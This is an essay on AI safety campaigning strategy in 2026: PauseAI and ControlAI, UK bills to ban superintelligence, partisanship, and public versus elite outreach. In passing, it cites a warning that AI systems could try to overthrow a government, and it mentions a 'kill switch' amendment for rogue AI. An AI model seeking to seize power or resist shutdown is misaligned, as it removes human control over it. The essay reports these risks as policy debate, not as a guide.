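Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because this would make AI a more important political issue and create demand for measures against all its risks. As with the data-centre protests, the strongest objection is that people want solutions to the problem that got them involved. Somebody who fears losing her job might be satisfied with money for retraining, and a parent with an age limit on chatbots, but neither policy would stop a company from building a system it can't control.

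PauseAI has tried to recruit people through concerns other than extinction, such as copyright. One of its organisers expected this to work in the way that veganism sometimes does, when people give up meat for environmental reasons and later come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody responded. Its media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put the threat of extinction at the centre of everything it did.

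His experience is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that conversion fails, because the artists never joined. They may have seen that PauseAI's real concern was something else, in which case a group that sincerely cared about artists' rights might have recruited them. Copyright also wasn't among the themes that did well in the experiments.

Some groups have formed coalitions without agreeing on their reasons for protesting or trying to convert each other's members. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a February 2026 march past OpenAI's office in London that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's existing harms. About 300 people came, roughly half from each group, and PauseAI calls it the largest protest yet that was only about the risks of AI.

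By the autumn, fear of extinction had led at least one person to join a group that began with present harms, a direction the debate rarely considers. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, had never taken direct action before she joined Pull the Plug. She told the reporter that she signed up after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risks. She said that articles about doom made it easy to believe it was too late, and that she wanted to show others they weren't powerless. If many people feel as she did, they may need something to do, whichever risk worries them.

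In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, reading about extinction also raised people's ratings of present harms, a slight sign of an effect in the same direction. The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend would need the reverse effect to last long enough to change which laws people support. No experiment described here tested that. Campaign groups could test it by recruiting volunteers with randomly assigned messages and asking them six months later what governments should do about the most advanced systems.

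Campaigners may not need to change what people fear about AI while they are asking for rules that address more than one fear. A parent who wants companies to test chatbots before children use them, and to report serious incidents, is asking for some of the same measures as a researcher who worries about losing control of AI. They would disagree about pausing development or limiting how powerful a system may become. Either measure could delay products that the parent finds useful, and she would have little reason to accept the delay unless she shared the researcher's fear.

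## Is the general public the wrong audience?

Some of the strongest supporters of AI regulation would rather campaigners didn't take the issue to the public. They fear that mass campaigns waste money on people with no power over AI policy, and that publicity can split voters by party, produce bad laws or excite investors. Supporters of public campaigns reply that the safety movement relied on private persuasion for years without getting strong laws.

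### Briefing the people who decide

Few people decide AI policy, so a campaigner with a small budget might do better to talk to those people directly. ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI that could outperform and overpower people), has tried this in Britain. In December 2024 about three of its staff, with no contacts in Parliament, began offering politicians private briefings. They explained the risk of extinction and asked each politician to sign a public statement.

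By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in devolved legislatures. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that about half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest at winning supporters. Zero Hour, which gets constituents to press their MPs over a climate and nature bill, won 246 supporters in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, while ControlAI won more than 90 a year. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and many of their figures come from ControlAI, so their praise deserves some caution.

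British supporters have also used ControlAI's email tool to send politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature. ControlAI's website, however, says that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages. Both accounts could be right if the emails made politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

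The statement was easier to sign than a call for a ban would have been. It mentions extinction, but its signatories ask only that Britain keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that Labour made that promise in its manifesto.

The signatures have led to plenty of activity in Parliament but no law. In January 2026 peers discussed superintelligence in two debates, and in one of them Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it but the government didn't. When peers asked about AI legislation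 in July, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's support. The government was still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

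Burnham did move in one respect. The letter had asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and on 30 November he told MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of that presidency. The letter came first, so it passes the hoop test as a cause. However, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that a cyberattack using AI tools had also just disrupted the government department that pays benefits. Burnham asked for human control, openness about risks and independent checks, which fall well short of a ban.

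ControlAI's experience partly undermines the argument for briefing the few people who decide policy, because ministers make most British AI policy and most of the politicians ControlAI met weren't ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. A small group may have to start with backbenchers, and 125 signatures give it a stronger case for meeting ministers. But so far the campaign has shown that briefings win politicians' support, which the government can ignore.

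One of the eight comparison campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, was very public and did win the law it wanted. It began in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. But the campaign had more than a hundred staff, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. Public campaigns can also fail to reach politicians. Greenpeace's volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and collected more than 220,000 pledges from voters for its Climate Vote campaign, but this produced only about 10,000 emails to candidates.

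### Losing one of the parties

Once an issue becomes prominent, parties have a reason to take opposite sides on it. Climate change is the usual example. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, supported a cap on carbon emissions, but within a few years hardly any Republicans in Congress would vote for one. People who oppose mass outreach on AI fear that the parties will split over AI in the same way.

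The British history suggests mass campaigning doesn't have to cause such a split. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously, right after one of the largest letter-writing campaigns in its history. Organised opposition among Conservative MPs came more than a decade later. According to lgonza, these MPs drew on the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which had spent 13 years building a case against climate policy. Campaigners may not be able to stop well-funded opponents from making an issue partisan by staying quiet.

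The Conservative Environment Network's caucus of MPs shrank from over 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election because the Conservatives lost seats. They won only 121, so about 40 percent of their MPs still belonged to the caucus, a slightly larger share than at its peak. The drop is therefore not evidence of a split in British climate politics, but it is a good reason for a campaign to recruit in more than one party.

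By the 2026 midterms, AI hadn't divided American voters as deeply as climate change had. In the October poll described earlier, Republicans in Iowa still preferred safety to faster innovation, though by a much smaller margin than the state's voters as a whole. A single poll can't show whether that gap is growing, and the questions in this one were about mild measures.

Politicians are further apart than voters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, are both on the left. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that after the Democrats' victory Yassamin Ansari, another Democratic representative, called for a pause, a new federal department and a permanent ban. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but some prominent conservatives disagree with him. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent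 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The inside strategy hasn't kept safety advocates out of partisan trouble either. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". They got both reputations without a mass movement. In Britain, the issue may not yet be partisan. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks an AI bill could attract both Reform UK and Green voters, who agree on very little else.

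### Crude demands and bad laws

Leicht's main worry is that the demands that rally a popular movement, such as bans on data centres, may make poor policy, and that existential risk could drop out of the law altogether. The data-centre votes described earlier support him, since they regulate buildings, not AI systems.

The obvious reply is that the people who draft a law don't have to be the people who rally public support for it. ControlAI makes a very simple public demand, but its *Campaign Statement* says that parliamentary lawyers helped it prepare a full draft bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities.

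Good lawyers can't remove every difficulty, because a developer might find out that a system can do these things only after building it. The bill therefore lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors" too, but officials would still have to decide what counts as one. The American ban proposal is cruder and pauses any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists. That is easier to check, but the limit is ten times lower than the one in SB 1047 and would cover many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. Experts would have to choose between a precise definition and an enforceable one even if the public never heard about the bill.

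Detailed proposals haven't fared better with the British government. Sobel's amendment on shutting down data centres provided for emergency exercises, notice to operators and a right to go to the High Court, but the government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

But even a carefully drafted bill can sound crude by the time the public hears about it. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had backed calls to prohibit "the development and operation of AI". The article mentioned superintelligence in the next sentence, but a quick reader would think the politicians wanted to ban chatbots. A legislator who supports a narrow ban could then have to spend her time denying that she wants a broader one.

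### Do warnings help to build the thing they warn about?

A person who hears that AI could soon be powerful enough to overthrow governments may decide to invest in it. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a role too. People worried about safety also founded Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has compared this to people very concerned about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

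Warnings have almost certainly encouraged some people to build AI, but it is much less clear how much they have sped up its progress. Google had already bought the AI company DeepMind before Bostrom's book came out, and other researchers would probably have discovered anyway that larger systems work better. The safety-minded founders may also have made their companies more careful than the companies that would have taken their place. Any confident estimate is mostly a guess, because we can't rerun the past decade without the warnings.

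This history is also a poor argument for speaking only to elites. The early warnings inspired wealthy investors and technical experts. Telling ordinary people that superintelligence is coming is much less likely to lead to a new AI company. And by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors had little need of a safety campaign to learn that AI was valuable.

Governments are a more serious concern, because a minister who learns that AI will be powerful may want her own country to have it. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the ControlAI campaign there. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. These aims don't necessarily conflict,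 since a country can build useful AI without building superintelligence, but a government could easily make the investment and ignore the threat.

### Danger as advertising

Critics also accuse AI companies of using claims of danger to sell their products. The suspicion about Evan Hubinger's post, described earlier, is one example. Anthropic's decision not to offer its model Mythos for general use because it was too dangerous can be read as caution or as marketing. The company gave up some sales, but it also got headlines about how powerful the model was, and it still supplied selected technology companies.

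A warning is more believable if it goes against the company's interests. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules. Such rules could slow its most profitable work, so its call for them is hard to explain as advertising. But TechRadar points out that a rich company can afford independent testing more easily than a small competitor can. OpenAI could believe the danger is real and also expect to benefit from the rules.

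The Labour MP Darren Jones argues that governments should step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine. His argument works well for inspections and disclosure, because an inspector can find out whether the danger is real. It works less well for a ban, which would cause large losses for no benefit if the warnings turned out to be marketing. Officials can depend less on the companies by employing their own experts, as Burnham did by relying on the AI Security Institute.

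### When the disaster doesn't come

Someone who warns of a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade will most likely look wrong even if the estimate is exactly right, because there is a 90 percent chance it won't happen. The public may then pay less attention to their next warning.

Recent warnings have come with short deadlines. In the public lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is a risk that AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. He helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots and later ran safety work at the US government's AI agency, so people will remember what he said. If no such attempt happens in 2027, they may remember his warning as a prediction that one would.

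Sceptics already argue that people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that friends and relatives often gave this reply. Campaigners can answer that the warning might have prevented the disaster, as a flood defence does. That is reasonable if they can point to something that changed, such as a dangerous release that somebody stopped, but without such evidence the same answer would excuse any failed prediction.

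Events since 2023 don't suggest that warnings about AI quickly lose credibility. No catastrophe followed the extinction statement, yet the warnings of 2026 got more attention, largely because of incidents such as the Hugging Face hack. Careful wording also helps, because a single quiet year can't disprove a cautious claim. Burnham, for example, told MPs that the AI Security Institute believes, though it isn't certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

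Reckless language can do damage sooner than a failed forecast. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later after clips circulated of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI. Transformer argues that a peaceful movement would give frightened people a better option than violence, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't produced much violence against oil executives. One attack doesn't show whether warnings make violence more likely, but campaigners who talk about human extinction have a strong reason to condemn violence.

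### Why talk to everyone?

Supporters of outreach think many officials already agree with them but lack the political support to act. An MP may leave a briefing convinced, then discover that the industry will oppose her, her party leaders want investment, and no constituent has ever raised the subject. Letters from two hundred constituents might help her where a second briefing wouldn't, because she could then tell her leaders that she was responding to voters.

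*Effective AI Outreach* makes the bolder claim that public concern drives government action, not the other way around. The essay credits Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with helping to bring about the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But in 2018 Greta Thunberg began the protest that became Fridays for Future, as Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts, and Extinction Rebellion started the same year. Neither could have contributed to the agreement, although older environmental groups may have. The essay's nuclear example fits the dates better, since mass protests came before the 1963 test ban treaty.

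The essay also reports a small study of whether the public can be persuaded. A hundred Americans each read one of four short pieces about catastrophic risk, and 79 percent said afterwards that they were more concerned. But the study had no control group, and a fifth of the participants were the author's friends and family. Participants were also asked directly whether the reading had changed their views, which encourages them to say yes.

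Another argument for outreach is that, at least in 2026, others will explain AI to the public even if safety campaigners don't. Transformer says that safety advocates' reluctance to speak publicly left a gap, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have filled. Fox News's coverage of China and "woke" AI, described earlier, is one example.

The last argument for addressing the general public applies whether or not it changes policy. If AI companies are risking everyone's lives, people have a right to know, even if they can do little about it. Sherman argues that the companies are changing society without people's consent. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how a small group of experts could know what is good for people they have never consulted. This is a good reason to be blunt, but also to be accurate, because people can't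 consent to a risk that somebody has exaggerated or hidden from them.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, bluntly tells the public that superintelligence threatens human extinction, that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat, and that governments must ban superintelligence worldwide. The second claim goes too far, because extra time could help researchers find ways to control AI or help governments negotiate the treaty that Miotti wants.

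### Who should speak, and when?

Many of these people disagree less than they seem to, because a movement can use both strategies. ControlAI briefs politicians privately while Miotti writes for a popular radio station's website. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February 2026, after their book had made their argument widely known, and he announced his proposal for a ban in September. The meeting shows how publicity can help campaigners get access to politicians, though it may not have caused the proposal.

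A division of labour only works if outsiders can tell the groups apart. Otherwise experts may lose credibility over something they had nothing to do with, as Leicht fears. A legislator who has just heard somebody call for burning down labs may be less willing to meet a researcher from the same movement. Expert groups therefore have good reason to be careful about whom they hire and march with, but they can't stop other people from campaigning.

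Timing matters too. Social Change Lab argues in Waging Nonviolence that shocking events usually amplify existing movements instead of creating new ones. On that view, campaigners should recruit supporters before the next disaster. Christiano spent years on research and government work, published little, and gave his lectures only when he thought the danger was close. If he's right about the timing, a mass movement that needs ten years to grow will be too late, and direct briefings would be faster. If dangerous systems are decades away, campaigners have more time to persuade voters.

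### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could randomly choose which constituencies campaigners contact first, then see whether politicians who hear from constituents before a briefing are more likely to act after it. They could ask Republicans and Democrats the same questions about AI rules every few months and see whether the gap widens when one party's leaders take up the issue. They could also measure whether people trust a forecaster less after a quiet year. It would be much harder to measure how far warnings have sped up AI development.

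Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose research showed that a quiet campaign was slightly more likely to produce a good law than a public one. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction should choose the quiet campaign, but someone who thinks people have a right to know about the risk might still choose the public one.

People also disagree about how much present harms matter compared with a catastrophe that may never happen, and about how candid campaigners have to be. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners should approach the subject through "side roads" such as children's safety and data centres. A parent who joined because of her child's chatbot might feel misled if she later learned that the organisers mainly wanted to stop superintelligence. The organisers could avoid this by telling her at the start, although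 some parents would then not join.
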